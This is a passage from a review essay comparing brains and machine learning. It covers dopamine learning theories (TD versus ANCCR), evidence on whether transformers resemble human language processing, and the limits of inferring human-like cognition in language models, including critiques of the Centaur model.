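In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific consequence of the TD rule. In the worked example, the delay's prediction is already 0.5 after one trial, while the light's is still 0. Withholding the reward on the second trial would therefore produce an error of −0.5 before the light had produced any error. Dopamine dips at missing rewards should thus appear earlier in learning than the response to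 the cue, or at least at the same time.

Burke and colleagues trained mice with a tone that was followed by sucrose half the time, so every mouse experienced many omissions. Dopamine responses to the tone emerged after about 25 omission trials on average, but dips when the reward was missing emerged only after about 107. ANCCR predicts this order because an animal must learn that the tone and the reward go together before it can recognize an omission.

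A dip might appear late just because it is hard to detect, since dopamine neurons already fire slowly and their firing can't fall much. Burke and colleagues partly address this by comparing each response with its own maximum. The response to the tone reached 95% of its maximum after 135 omission trials, while the dip took 176 to reach half its maximum. The comparison comes from only six mice, but the difference is large. A TD model could fit the result if animals learned when a reward comes only after learning that the cue predicts it. Burke and colleagues note that such a model would conflict with the gradual backward shift that Amo and colleagues reported.

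The same paper reports that mice need proportionally fewer rewards to learn an association when the rewards are further apart. Mice that received a tone and a reward about once a minute needed 94 trials, and mice that received them about every ten minutes needed only 8.8, so both groups took roughly an hour and a half of training. When the reward followed only half the tones, which doubled the time between rewards, mice needed about half as many rewards. The rule did not hold at intervals of an hour, where mice took 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

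ANCCR explains the rule because it updates an association only when a reward arrives, and must give each update more weight when rewards are rare. Standard TD models are compatible with the result but don't predict it, because their learning rate is a free parameter. A TD model with a learning rate scaled to the time between rewards fitted the behavior much better than an ordinary one, though not quite as well as ANCCR. Burke and colleagues call the scaling ad hoc because TD learning gives no reason for it.

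ANCCR also made a successful prediction about dopamine "ramps", gradual rises as a reward approaches. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) played mice a tone whose pitch changed steadily until the reward. Dopamine ramped up when the average gap between trials was 8 seconds but not when it was 55 seconds. TD theorists can explain ramps too, for instance by proposing that the animal is uncertain how close the reward is and repeatedly corrects its estimate, but ANCCR predicted in advance that the gap between trials would matter.

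### Evidence for looking forward

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, found a case that favors TD learning. They taught mice that odor A led to water 75% of the time, then gave two groups of them the same number of extra rewards at other times. One group got these rewards without warning, while the other always smelled odor C first.

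In both groups, water still followed odor A 75% of the time, but only half of all rewards now came after odor A. A theory based on how often odor A precedes a reward should predict the same result for both groups. But the mice that got unannounced rewards licked less after odor A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. In the group with odor C, licking hardly changed and the dopamine response fell much less.

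TD learning can explain this because the last term in the TD error subtracts the prediction just before the cue. If unannounced water may arrive at any moment, a mouse already expects some reward while it waits, so odor A raises its prediction by less. For instance, if odor A brings a prediction of 0.75 and the prediction beforehand rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the error at the odor falls from 0.65 to 0.35. When odor C announces the extra water, a waiting mouse is always at least a few seconds away from that water, so discounting keeps its prediction lower.

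This explanation works only if the TD model has the right states between trials. A model with no states between trials predicted no change in either group, and one with a perfect clock between trials predicted about the same fall in both. The best model had two states between trials, an early "wait" state and a later one in which the next trial might start at any moment. In this model, the mouse grows steadily more confident that it has reached the second state. The model also matched the way the mice stopped licking after odor B, which signaled no reward, and then slowly started again.

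Jeong and colleagues had criticized this practice of trying several sets of states until one fits. Qian and colleagues answered by training recurrent neural networks that received only the odors and rewards, with the TD error as their training signal. The networks reproduced the dopamine results and developed internal states much like those of the best model. This is a good reply because nobody chose the networks' states by hand. A commentary in the same journal, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the results reaffirm the TD account against recent challenges.

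Defenders of ANCCR appeal to generalization. If mice treat odors A and C as partly the same cue, a reward after C will do less to weaken the link between rewards and A. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, report signs of such generalization between tones. Their main result is a new problem for TD models. Mice learned that tones A and B each led to sucrose half the time. One group then heard A without reward until they stopped responding to it. When the rewards came back, these mice relearned A within a few trials, so they had kept the memory. A second group had the same procedure, but with rewarded B trials mixed in. They relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

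ANCCR predicts this because each reward that comes without A weakens the memory that A precedes rewards. Inhibiting dopamine neurons at the rewards that followed B preserved the memory of A. Some TD models can explain the first two groups by assuming that the mice infer whether they are in a new situation. To test that idea, the researchers gave another group several days of A without reward, followed by days of B with reward. If the idea were right, these mice should already have stored A safely as part of an old situation, but they too relearned it slowly. Recurrent networks like those Qian and colleagues used also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

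Each theory now has supporting results that are hard to explain with the other. Namboodiri's laboratory produced most of the evidence for ANCCR, while Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators produced much of the recent evidence for TD learning. It would help if independent groups repeated the decisive experiments, especially if both sides specified their models' states and settings beforehand. Both theories may also be wrong. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, for example, rejects all models descended from Rescorla and Wagner's and starts from the timing of events instead.

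### A circuit that takes a difference

Uchida's laboratory has also looked for the neural circuit that computes the TD error. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) trained mice with an odor followed by artificial stimulation of dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens instead of a real reward. The dopamine neurons gradually came to respond to the odor, dip in activity when the stimulation was omitted, and respond less to expected stimulation. This is the full TD pattern, but the odor responses and dips were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water.

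During this training, the responses of D1 cells in the accumbens to the odor came to resemble *V*, the prediction of reward. Campbell and colleagues therefore stimulated D1 cells directly in untrained mice, using seven patterns that included steady trains and ramps. If these cells carry *V*, dopamine should follow γ*V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*). It should rise when the stimulation starts, drop when it stops, and stay slightly below baseline while it holds steady, because γ*V* − *V* is negative whenever γ is below 1. Dopamine showed all three responses, and a mathematical model needed one temporal difference to describe them. Adding more did not improve the model.

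The team also estimated γ from the circuit at 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 that an earlier experiment had found in mice by other means, though another had found about 0.9. Silencing the accumbens in mice that worked for real water gave further support. It made dopamine responses to predicted rewards much larger and responses to the cue smaller, as one would expect after removing a prediction from the equation.

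This comes close to meeting Geiger, Harding and Icard's causal standard for a shared mechanism, because the researchers set the value of one variable and checked that the next one changed as the algorithm requires. It is unusually direct evidence that a brain carries out one step of a machine-learning algorithm, but it doesn't show that mice acquire their predictions by TD learning. A circuit that takes the difference between successive inputs will do so however the brain learned those inputs.

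The TD account is therefore well supported at Marr's top level, that animals learn to anticipate future reward and that dopamine helps them do so. ANCCR's supporters accept this, though dopamine seems to help animals learn about more than reward. The dispute is at the middle level, over whether animals update forward predictions from moment to moment or work backward from each reward. TD-Gammon's success doesn't help settle it, because both methods can learn which cues lead to reward.

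## Transformers and human language

Researchers have found a circuit in mice that computes something very like the TD error, but they have nothing comparable for language. They can seldom record from single neurons in people who are reading or listening, and they can't freely switch those neurons on and off. The evidence that transformers resemble the human language system therefore comes mainly from brain fit, from behavior and from the success of the models. People cite that success in support of three claims:

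- The brain constantly predicts upcoming words.
- People can learn a language without innate grammar.
- The brain computes something like attention.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, a brain could predict words without anything like attention, and it could use innate grammar to do so.

If a language model gave a word the probability *P* before it arrived, the word's surprisal is

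surprisal = −log₂ *P*.

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/32 has 5 bits. Training lowers the average surprisal. Inside the model, each word has a contextual embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the words before it, so "shot" gets different numbers in a sentence about cameras than in one about basketball. Older static embeddings, such as GloVe, give a word the same numbers in every sentence.

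### Brain fit and next-word prediction

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings: brain scans of people reading short passages, electrode recordings from people reading separate sentences, and scans of people listening to stories. The best model was GPT2-XL, a transformer from 2019, which reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories. The ceilings were low. For the passages, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, so even a model that reached it would account for only about 10% of the variation in the scans.

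Models that were better at predicting the next word also fit brain data better, with an average correlation of 0.44. Scores on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with this fit. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the human language system is optimized for prediction.

The researchers also tested the models before any training. With random weights, GPT2-XL still averaged about 51% of the ceiling, while a random embedding of the same size, without a transformer, stayed below 15%. They took this as a sign that the transformer architecture itself contributes to the match.

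Much of this evidence has not held up, partly because of how the study divided its data. Each passage in the first dataset has three or four sentences, and the scans of neighboring sentences resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with language, such as slow drift in the signal. Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled the sentences before choosing which to hold out for testing. A model could therefore train on three sentences of a passage and do well on the fourth just by predicting a scan similar to those of its neighbors.

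In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a control with no information about words. It only gives similar numbers to nearby sentences in a passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. On the shuffled data, the control beat GPT2-XL, and it accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one passage experiment and 62.7% in the other. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the control predicted nothing useful, as expected. GPT2-XL still predicted the passage data, but it predicted the story data no better than chance.

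They then added simple features one at a time to see how much of GPT2-XL's fit remained. The table shows the share of its fit to the passage data that these features could account for.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| … plus static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| … plus the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
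| … plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Sentence length and position alone accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the untrained GPT2-XL's fit. A random network carries information about length because its units tend to have positive activity, so their total activity over a sentence is larger when the sentence is longer. It carries information about position because it adds a code to each word for its place in the text. The fit of untrained models is therefore very weak evidence that transformers are built like the brain.

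Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 models on the same three datasets in a larger follow-up, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the correlation between next-word prediction and brain fit was no longer significant among models with contextual embeddings. It appeared only when the comparison included static embeddings, which are worse at both.

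These results don't discredit the whole field. Samuel Nastase, who has coauthored other comparisons of language models with brains, reviewed an earlier version of the follow-up in *Open reviews* (2025). He called its methodological criticism "unequivocally correct" but warned readers not to overgeneralize it. Most of the other studies he checked had held out continuous stretches of data. Some of these studies, which had about 100 participants or hours of stories per person, still found that models that were better at prediction fit brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues agree that shuffled data is rare in the wider literature. They found it in only one of 28 studies that used other datasets. They also note that a word's position in a sentence may be more than a nuisance variable, since activity at many electrodes rises as a reader builds up the sentence's meaning.

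Even a solid correlation would not show that the brain is trying to predict words. A model that predicts text well has to represent much about it, including topic, syntax and word meaning, and a brain that represents the same things for another purpose would match it too. Antonello and Huth (2024) defend this explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, noting that within a single model, the layers that best predict future words are not the ones that best fit the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that intermediate layers fit the brain better than the output layer.

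### What newer comparisons add

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the strictest recent test. To pass the first stage, a model had to predict held-out brain recordings better than both simple features and the best of several controls, such as the model's own activity shifted in time. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat the simple features, but none of those also beat the best control. Later stages tested, for instance, whether removing one kind of information from the model hurt its predictions in the expected places. All 146 final verdicts went against the models. The method could detect a real match, since brain activity from one recording session passed one of the tests against activity from another session, and an artificial signal passed them all.

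This is a useful warning about raw scores but weaker evidence that models and brains have nothing in common. One dataset supplied 378 of the 414 comparisons. Only 35 of the raw scores were positive, whereas other studies routinely find positive fits, so the models may have had little chance of fitting the processed data.

Other work supports the opposite conclusion. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations between models and brain activity survive when researchers reduce the number of dimensions in the models, which answers a common worry that high dimensionality produces them. It also reports that the correlations are specific to models trained on human language. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the brain responses models explained poorly mostly involved social and emotional understanding and physical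 common sense. Further training of GPT2-XL on these subjects improved its fit to brain responses.

Language models have not kept matching the brain more closely as they have become more skilled. In November 2025, researchers at EPFL, MIT and Georgia Tech reported that the correlation between models and the brain's language network changes considerably during training. They found that this correlation follows a model's grammatical ability more closely than its knowledge and reasoning, and that its link with next-word prediction weakens once models surpass people at that task.

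### Brain activity before a word begins

If the brain predicts words, traces of a word might appear in brain activity before the person hears it. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for these traces in nine people with epilepsy who already had electrodes on their brains, as they listened to a 30-minute podcast.

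First they tested how well people can predict the next word. Fifty other participants went through the transcript and guessed each of its 5,113 words from the ten before it. They were right 28% of the time on average, against 6% for always guessing "the". The words they could predict were mostly predictable for GPT-2 too, with a correlation of 0.79. This shows that people can predict words when asked. The results are weaker evidence about mechanism, because GPT-2 learned from text that people wrote.

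Goldstein and colleagues used the embedding of each word to predict activity at 160 electrodes in listeners who had not been asked to predict anything. These predictions were better than chance from as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2's best guess was wrong, activity before the word matched the guess, and activity afterward matched the word that came. Activity about 400 milliseconds after the start of a word was also higher for words with high surprisal. The researchers concluded that brains and language models both predict the next word, register surprise when it arrives, and represent words in context. They did not claim that the two share internal mechanisms.

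The weak point is that neighboring words carry information about each other. Someone who knows that the current word is "Holmes" can guess that the previous word was "Sherlock". A regression that uses the embedding of "Holmes" may therefore predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the listener never anticipates the next word.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this by replacing the brain data with two things that cannot predict: the sequence of static word embeddings and the sound of the speech. In both, a word's embedding predicted what came before the word, and did so better for predictable words. These were the two main signs of prediction in the brain data. Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out such effects by removing pairs of words that occurred more than once,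 but the signs persisted in the sound recordings after the same correction. The brain may still predict words, but this method can't show that it does, because it finds the same signs in recordings that cannot predict.

A later preprint, *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, compared brain activity before and after the start of each word and found no stable code shared by the two periods. A shared code would be expected if the brain prepared for a word by activating its usual response early. A reviewer objected that a prediction could take a more abstract form and change when the word arrives. The researchers replied that if the brain held future words in any form a linear map can read, adding those words' embeddings should have improved their predictions of current brain activity, and it did not. They accepted that their first result rules out only one kind of prediction.

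### Larger models and reading times

People take longer to read less predictable words, so reading times can be used to test language models against human behavior. Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting reading times, with a correlation of 0.67.

The trend reverses among larger models. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler compared models of different sizes within several transformer families. The larger models predicted text better, but their surprisal values matched people's reading times less well. The worst errors included names, which slowed readers more than the larger models' surprisal predicted. In a companion experiment, the match was best after about two billion words and word fragments of training text, and then declined. Large models are trained on so much text that they can easily predict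 rare words that still slow ordinary readers.

The two results also come from different methods. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted a regression to the models' internal activity, which can select whichever features best predict the human data. Oh and Schuler used surprisal, a measure of difficulty based on the models' own word predictions. Surprisal is the better test of whether the words a model predicts poorly are also the ones that surprise readers. As with image classifiers and IT cortex, models matched humans more closely as they improved at their task, but only up to a point, after which they matched less closely.

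Reading times and the brain's response after a word begins are still good evidence that predictability matters to comprehension, but they don't show that readers predict words in advance. A predictable word may just be easier to fit into the sentence once it has arrived, and the first proposal to use surprisal in this field treated it as a measure of how hard that is. It remains plausible that the brain predicts upcoming words, and decades of experiments on expectation support the idea. Language models have given researchers a much better way to measure predictability, but their success adds little to the case that the brain, too, is trying to predict the next word.

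### The dispute over innate grammar

Children learn the rules of their language from a limited sample of sentences. According to the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, associated with Noam Chomsky, they could not do this without strong innate biases that are specific to language.

English questions are the usual example. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" might conclude that speakers form the question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results only for sentences like "The dog that is barking is hungry", where the first rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hardly ever make this mistake, although they hear few sentences that would show that the first rule is wrong.

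Steven Piantadosi argues that language models undercut this reasoning. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* recounts his point that the models acquire intricate patterns of syntax and meaning through prediction alone, without being given grammatical rules or an innate Universal Grammar. On this view, the models are a how-possibly explanation that counts against the argument even if they don't resemble children.

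Critics dispute different parts of this argument. Jordan Kodner and colleagues say that the models learn from vastly more text than a child hears, and that a scientific theory should offer an explanation people can interpret as well as accurate predictions. The second point is a fair objection to replacing linguistics with language models, but it doesn't help the poverty of the stimulus argument, because a counterexample can refute that argument without explaining anything.

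Danny Fox and Roni Katzir argue that language models miss basic properties of human language. One is the distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker can do with limited memory and attention. People lose track of a sentence like "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", but they can work out with pencil and paper that it is grammatical. A language model assigns the sentence a single probability, which combines whether it is grammatical with how often people say such things.

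Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, observe that the distinction between competence and performance applies to models as well as humans. Linguists who attribute human errors to failures of performance, rather than a lack of competence, should consider whether the same is true of some of a model's errors. They should have independent evidence for this explanation in either case.

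Jeffrey Bowers makes the most direct objection to the learning claim. In a comment on *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, he summarizes his 2025 review of a dozen or more studies that claimed language models remove the need for innate biases. He says none of the studies tested this claim severely, because they gave the models far more data than children get, easier tasks, information that children lack, or a short-term memory of hundreds or thousands of words.

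This is a strong objection, but it shows only that the studies failed to refute the argument. A model might still succeed in a fair test, so the next step is to make the conditions fairer.

### Models trained on child-sized data

A common estimate is that children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while large models train on trillions. At a child's rate, hearing one trillion words would take 130,000 years.

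Competitors in the BabyLM Challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues launched in 2023, train the best language model they can on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. The text includes transcribed speech to children, children's books and subtitles. Many of the tests measure whether the model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair that differs in one detail, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". The 2023 winners outscored some models that had trained on trillions of words.

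This greatly weakens, but doesn't remove, the objection that language models need thousands of times as much data as children. The winning models trained on the same text many times, and most of their gains came from better engineering rather than more childlike learning. Attempts to imitate development by starting with simple text mostly failed. The models also received separate written words, whereas children have to find the words in a stream of sound. But children can see what people are talking about and ask questions, which the text-only models could not do, so the comparison is unfair in both directions.

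Choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair is also easier than generalizing as a child does. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on transcripts of speech to children, then tested them on English questions of the kind described above. The networks learned to form simple questions, but on sentences where the two rules give different results, they behaved more as if they had learned the wrong rule. This is the best direct evidence that an ordinary network needs something more than a child's linguistic input, which could be an innate bias toward grammatical structure or knowledge of what the sentences mean.

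Another possible test is how well models fit brain recordings. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported that models fit them well even when trained on about as much language as a child hears. But Hadidi and colleagues list this study among those that shuffled their data, so the result is weak evidence until someone repeats the analysis with whole passages held out.

### Impossible languages

Another objection is that language models learn too much. No known human language has a rule such as "put the word for 'not' after the third word of the sentence". Chomsky and others claim that children could not learn "impossible" languages with such rules in the normal way, but that language models learn them as easily as real ones. If so, the models lack whatever bias shapes human languages.

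In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this with small GPT-2 models. They altered 100 million words of English, for instance by shuffling the words, reversing part of each sentence, or moving verb endings four words later. The models learned the altered languages less efficiently than English, though for some alterations the difference was small.

Later studies have not consistently reproduced these results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the experiment to 12 languages in 2025 and found that GPT-2 mostly learned a real language more easily than its altered versions, but did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. The same year, Imry Ziv and colleagues tested other languages and alterations and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and altered languages equally easily.

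The choice of alterations probably explains much of the conflict. Shuffled text has less structure, which makes it hard for any learner, so a model's difficulty with it is not evidence about human language in particular. The verb endings are a better test, but the linguist Tim Hunter objected that Kallini's team compared a rule that counts words with a rule that leaves the ending on the verb. The models might have struggled with the distance instead of the counting. A fairer comparison would move the ending equally far using a rule based on phrases, as real languages do.

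The human side of the comparison is also uncertain, since nobody can raise a child on an impossible language. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese and invented rules that depended on counting words. The participants learned both, but activity in Broca's area, a region important for language, rose with learning only for the real rules. So the evidence that people can't learn such invented rules is too weak to support the argument, and learning both kinds of rules equally well would not by itself distinguish a model from adults.

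Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both worked on the 2024 experiment, defend a middle position in a 2025 article. They see language models as a proof of concept for theories in which grammar is gradual, probabilistic and learned from use, because those theories were once too vague to build and test. But they don't think the models make linguistic theory obsolete. On their view, the useful question is which biases a learner needs, since transformers have biases too. Critics can accept that question and still reply that GPT-2's biases differ from human ones.

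The strongest version of the innateness claim, that no system can acquire complex grammar from examples without built-in grammatical rules, is false. The weaker version, that a child with a child's experience and memory needs some bias specific to language, remains open. BabyLM has made it less secure, but the experiment on English questions shows that a model can achieve low surprisal without generalizing as children do.

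### Attention and the hippocampus

How well transformers predict brain activity is weak evidence that the brain computes something like attention. Schrimpf and colleagues found that transformers predicted it better than recurrent networks did. But when Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentences or stories, they found no consistent advantage over newer recurrent networks, which don't use the transformer's form of attention. The fit of untrained transformers has also turned out to reflect position and word rate, and the tests on artificial networks with known designs showed that such scores are a poor guide to architecture. The more interesting evidence comes from mathematics and memory research.

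In a transformer, each word produces three lists of numbers: a query *q*, which stands for what the word is looking for, a key *k*, which other words' queries are compared with, and a value *v*, which is the information it passes on. A word with query *q* receives a mixture of the values,

*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, where *w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ) / [exp(*q*·*k*₁) + exp(*q*·*k*₂) + …].

The product *q*·*k*ᵢ measures how well the query matches a key. Real transformers also divide it by a constant. If three words score 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the best match gets most of the weight.

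This is also a way to recall a memory from a cue. Suppose a network stores pairs of patterns, such as a place *k* and what the animal saw there, *v*, by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. The connections then hold the matrix

*M* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + …,

and presenting a new place *q* as a cue gives

*Mq* = (*k*₁·*q*)*v*₁ + (*k*₂·*q*)*v*₂ + ….

The result is a mixture of stored sights, each weighted by how well its stored place matches the cue. This is attention without the exponential and the division, which concentrate the weight on the best matches.

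In 2022 James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens used this relationship to connect transformers to an existing model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. That model moves through an environment and predicts its next sensory input by combining a code for its location with memories of what it sensed at each location. The researchers built a transformer in which the location code supplied the queries and keys, and sensory input supplied the values. The transformer updated its location code with every movement, whereas many language models number positions in advance. After training, the location code contained patterns like those of grid cells, and the units that computed the attention weights behaved like place cells. The transformer version also performed much better than the original.

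The mathematical link holds between a modified transformer and a *model* of the hippocampus. Whether the hippocampus works that way is a separate question, and the emergence of grid-like units is only weak evidence that it does, since grids in trained networks can depend heavily on the researchers' choices. Before the link to transformers was made, Whittington and colleagues had tested one prediction of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine on recordings from rodents. When an animal enters a new environment, its place cells change where they fire. The model implied that they should still keep some of their relation to the grid cells, and the recordings showed that they did. This supports the idea that the hippocampus binds locations to sensations, but that idea would be true even if the brain recalled those memories without anything like the exponential weighting.

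Li Ji-An and colleagues extended the analogy to human memory in 2024, showing that certain attention units in language models behave like a standard psychological model of how people recall lists. These units find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Similarly, people who have just recalled one item on a list tend to recall the next one. The resemblance is between two models and a pattern of behavior, so it doesn't reveal what neurons do.

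A direct test would resemble the experiments on dopamine. Researchers would alter one stored association, or the cue, and check whether recall changes in the proportions the attention formula requires. Nobody seems to have done this in a living brain. Even a positive result would concern memory for places and events, and would not show that the same operation links the words of a sentence. The hippocampus is not part of the language network that Schrimpf and colleagues studied. Also, a listener, unlike a transformer, doesn't keep a separate record of every earlier word to consult when the next one arrives.

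## Inferring AI cognition from human cases

People also reason in the opposite direction, from what they know about humans to claims about language models. When a chatbot apologizes, explains how it solved a problem or describes itself as curious, people tend to attribute to it the mental states and processes that would lie behind the same words from a person.

If a language model adds numbers the way a person does, then the person also adds numbers the way the model does. But evidence of similarity can support an inference in one direction more than the other, because its weight depends on how each system came to behave as it does. Brains did not learn to see by imitating convolutional networks, whereas language models learned to write by imitating people, so they would produce human-like text whether or not they shared the human process behind it.

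People can infer a good deal about each other from words because they share an ancestry that language models lack.

### Imitation as a common cause

A language model's output can match a person's even if nothing inside the model resembles what happened inside the person. Human thought shapes human text, which then shapes what the model writes, so the outputs can match because of this common cause. Similarly, a loudspeaker has no strings but can sound like a violin because a violin shaped the recording it plays.

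Suppose a system writes "I double-checked that", and someone starts with 0.2 confidence that it really checked its answer. The figures below are invented.

| Source of the sentence | Chance of the sentence if it checked | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.67 |
| A model trained on human text | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.21 |
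| A machine that never encountered human text | 0.8 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.95 |

The model's sentence is almost no evidence, because people often write such things after solving a problem and the model learned to write what people write. The same sentence would be very strong evidence if it came from a machine that had never been exposed to human language.

Collecting more human-like behaviors doesn't necessarily strengthen the evidence that an AI shares a human cognitive process. Suppose each of ten behaviors has a 0.9 chance of appearing if the process is shared and a 0.6 chance if it is not. If the ten were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. But a model that lacks the process and imitates people well will probably show all ten, and one that imitates them badly may show none. If a model without the process has a 0.6 chance of being a good imitator, all ten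 behaviors together are little more evidence than one of them.

A model that imitates human text may still share a process with humans. The best way to predict the answer to a sum is to add the numbers, and a model trained to predict text may well learn to do so. Training on human text can therefore raise the prior probability of a shared process, but it also makes humanlike behavior weaker evidence of one. Behavior is more informative when the training text would not have supplied it, or when experimenters change something that should matter only if the process is shared.

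Language models make some reasoning errors that look human. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds, and they do better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) reports the same advantage in several models. The models may share whatever makes familiar situations easier for people to reason about. But realistic rules are also more common in text, so a system that learned from text should do better with them whether or not it shares this with people.

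*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) used 150 puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a colony doubles in size every day and reaches full size after 60 days, when was it half that size? Many people say 30 days, but the answer is 59. The earliest and smallest models mostly gave evasive or confused answers. Larger models made the same error as people, and the error disappeared in ChatGPT. Psychologists explain the human error as a failure to check a quick intuition. Something similar may have happened in the models, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models learned to give the common wrong answer first and the right one later.

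### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a single model designed to predict human behavior in any experiment that can be described in words. The researchers built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments, all transcribed into text. The added weights amount to only 0.15% of the original model's.

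The team scored each prediction by

−ln(probability the model gave to the choice the person made),

so lower is better. For people whose data Centaur had not seen, its average score was 0.44, against 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for the original Llama. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

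Centaur also did well on some tasks that differed from its training data. Psych-101 includes a task about spaceships that search for treasure, and when the story was changed to magic carpets, Centaur still predicted people's choices best. It also did well on a three-option version of a gambling task and on logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data. When it played a two-option gambling task by itself, its average reward was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8. Its simulated players also differed from one another in some of the ways that real players do.

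This predictive record is impressive, but the common-cause problem is unusually clear here because Centaur was trained directly on human choices. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object that Binz's team never tested it severely and that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. In his comment on *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Bowers reports that Centaur can often recall 256 digits correctly, whereas people manage about seven. He also reports that it can respond accurately in a reaction-time task in one millisecond, or in any other time the experimenters request.

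A system with anything like human short-term memory would have practically no chance of recalling 256 digits, as Centaur did. This refutes the claim that Centaur and people share a memory mechanism, however well Centaur predicts people's behavior on ordinary memory tasks. A transformer can access every earlier digit in its input, so it doesn't need a seven-digit store. The reaction-time result is less surprising, since Centaur produces a reaction time by writing a number, which isn't tied to how much computation the model did. Neither result shows that Centaur is a wrong model of other behavior, such as how people explore unfamiliar options.

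Bowers's team submitted its critique to *Nature*. According to Bowers, the editor declined it because Centaur's developers had acknowledged that the model is not a theory and because no one should expect it to match people in extreme situations. Bowers replies that it is not extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory. That seems right if Centaur is supposed to explain memory, but his objection matters much less if Centaur is only supposed to predict choices in ordinary experiments.

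Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested what its predictions depend on. They took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and changed its input in three ways:

- They removed the task instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the sequence of keys that the participant pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time.

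Centaur beat the specialized cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. When given only the key presses, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

The key-press result is the most damaging, because it shows that a system can predict people better than a good cognitive model without any information about the task. The result with the misleading instruction to press J is harder to interpret, because Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and the transcript shows that person pressing other keys. A sensible human forecaster might ignore the instruction too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original input than with any of the altered versions, so it makes some use of the context.

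Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither paper, says in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the critics have done enough to "shift the burden of proof" but have not refuted the wider research program. Ding says the work is not meant to deny Centaur's value.

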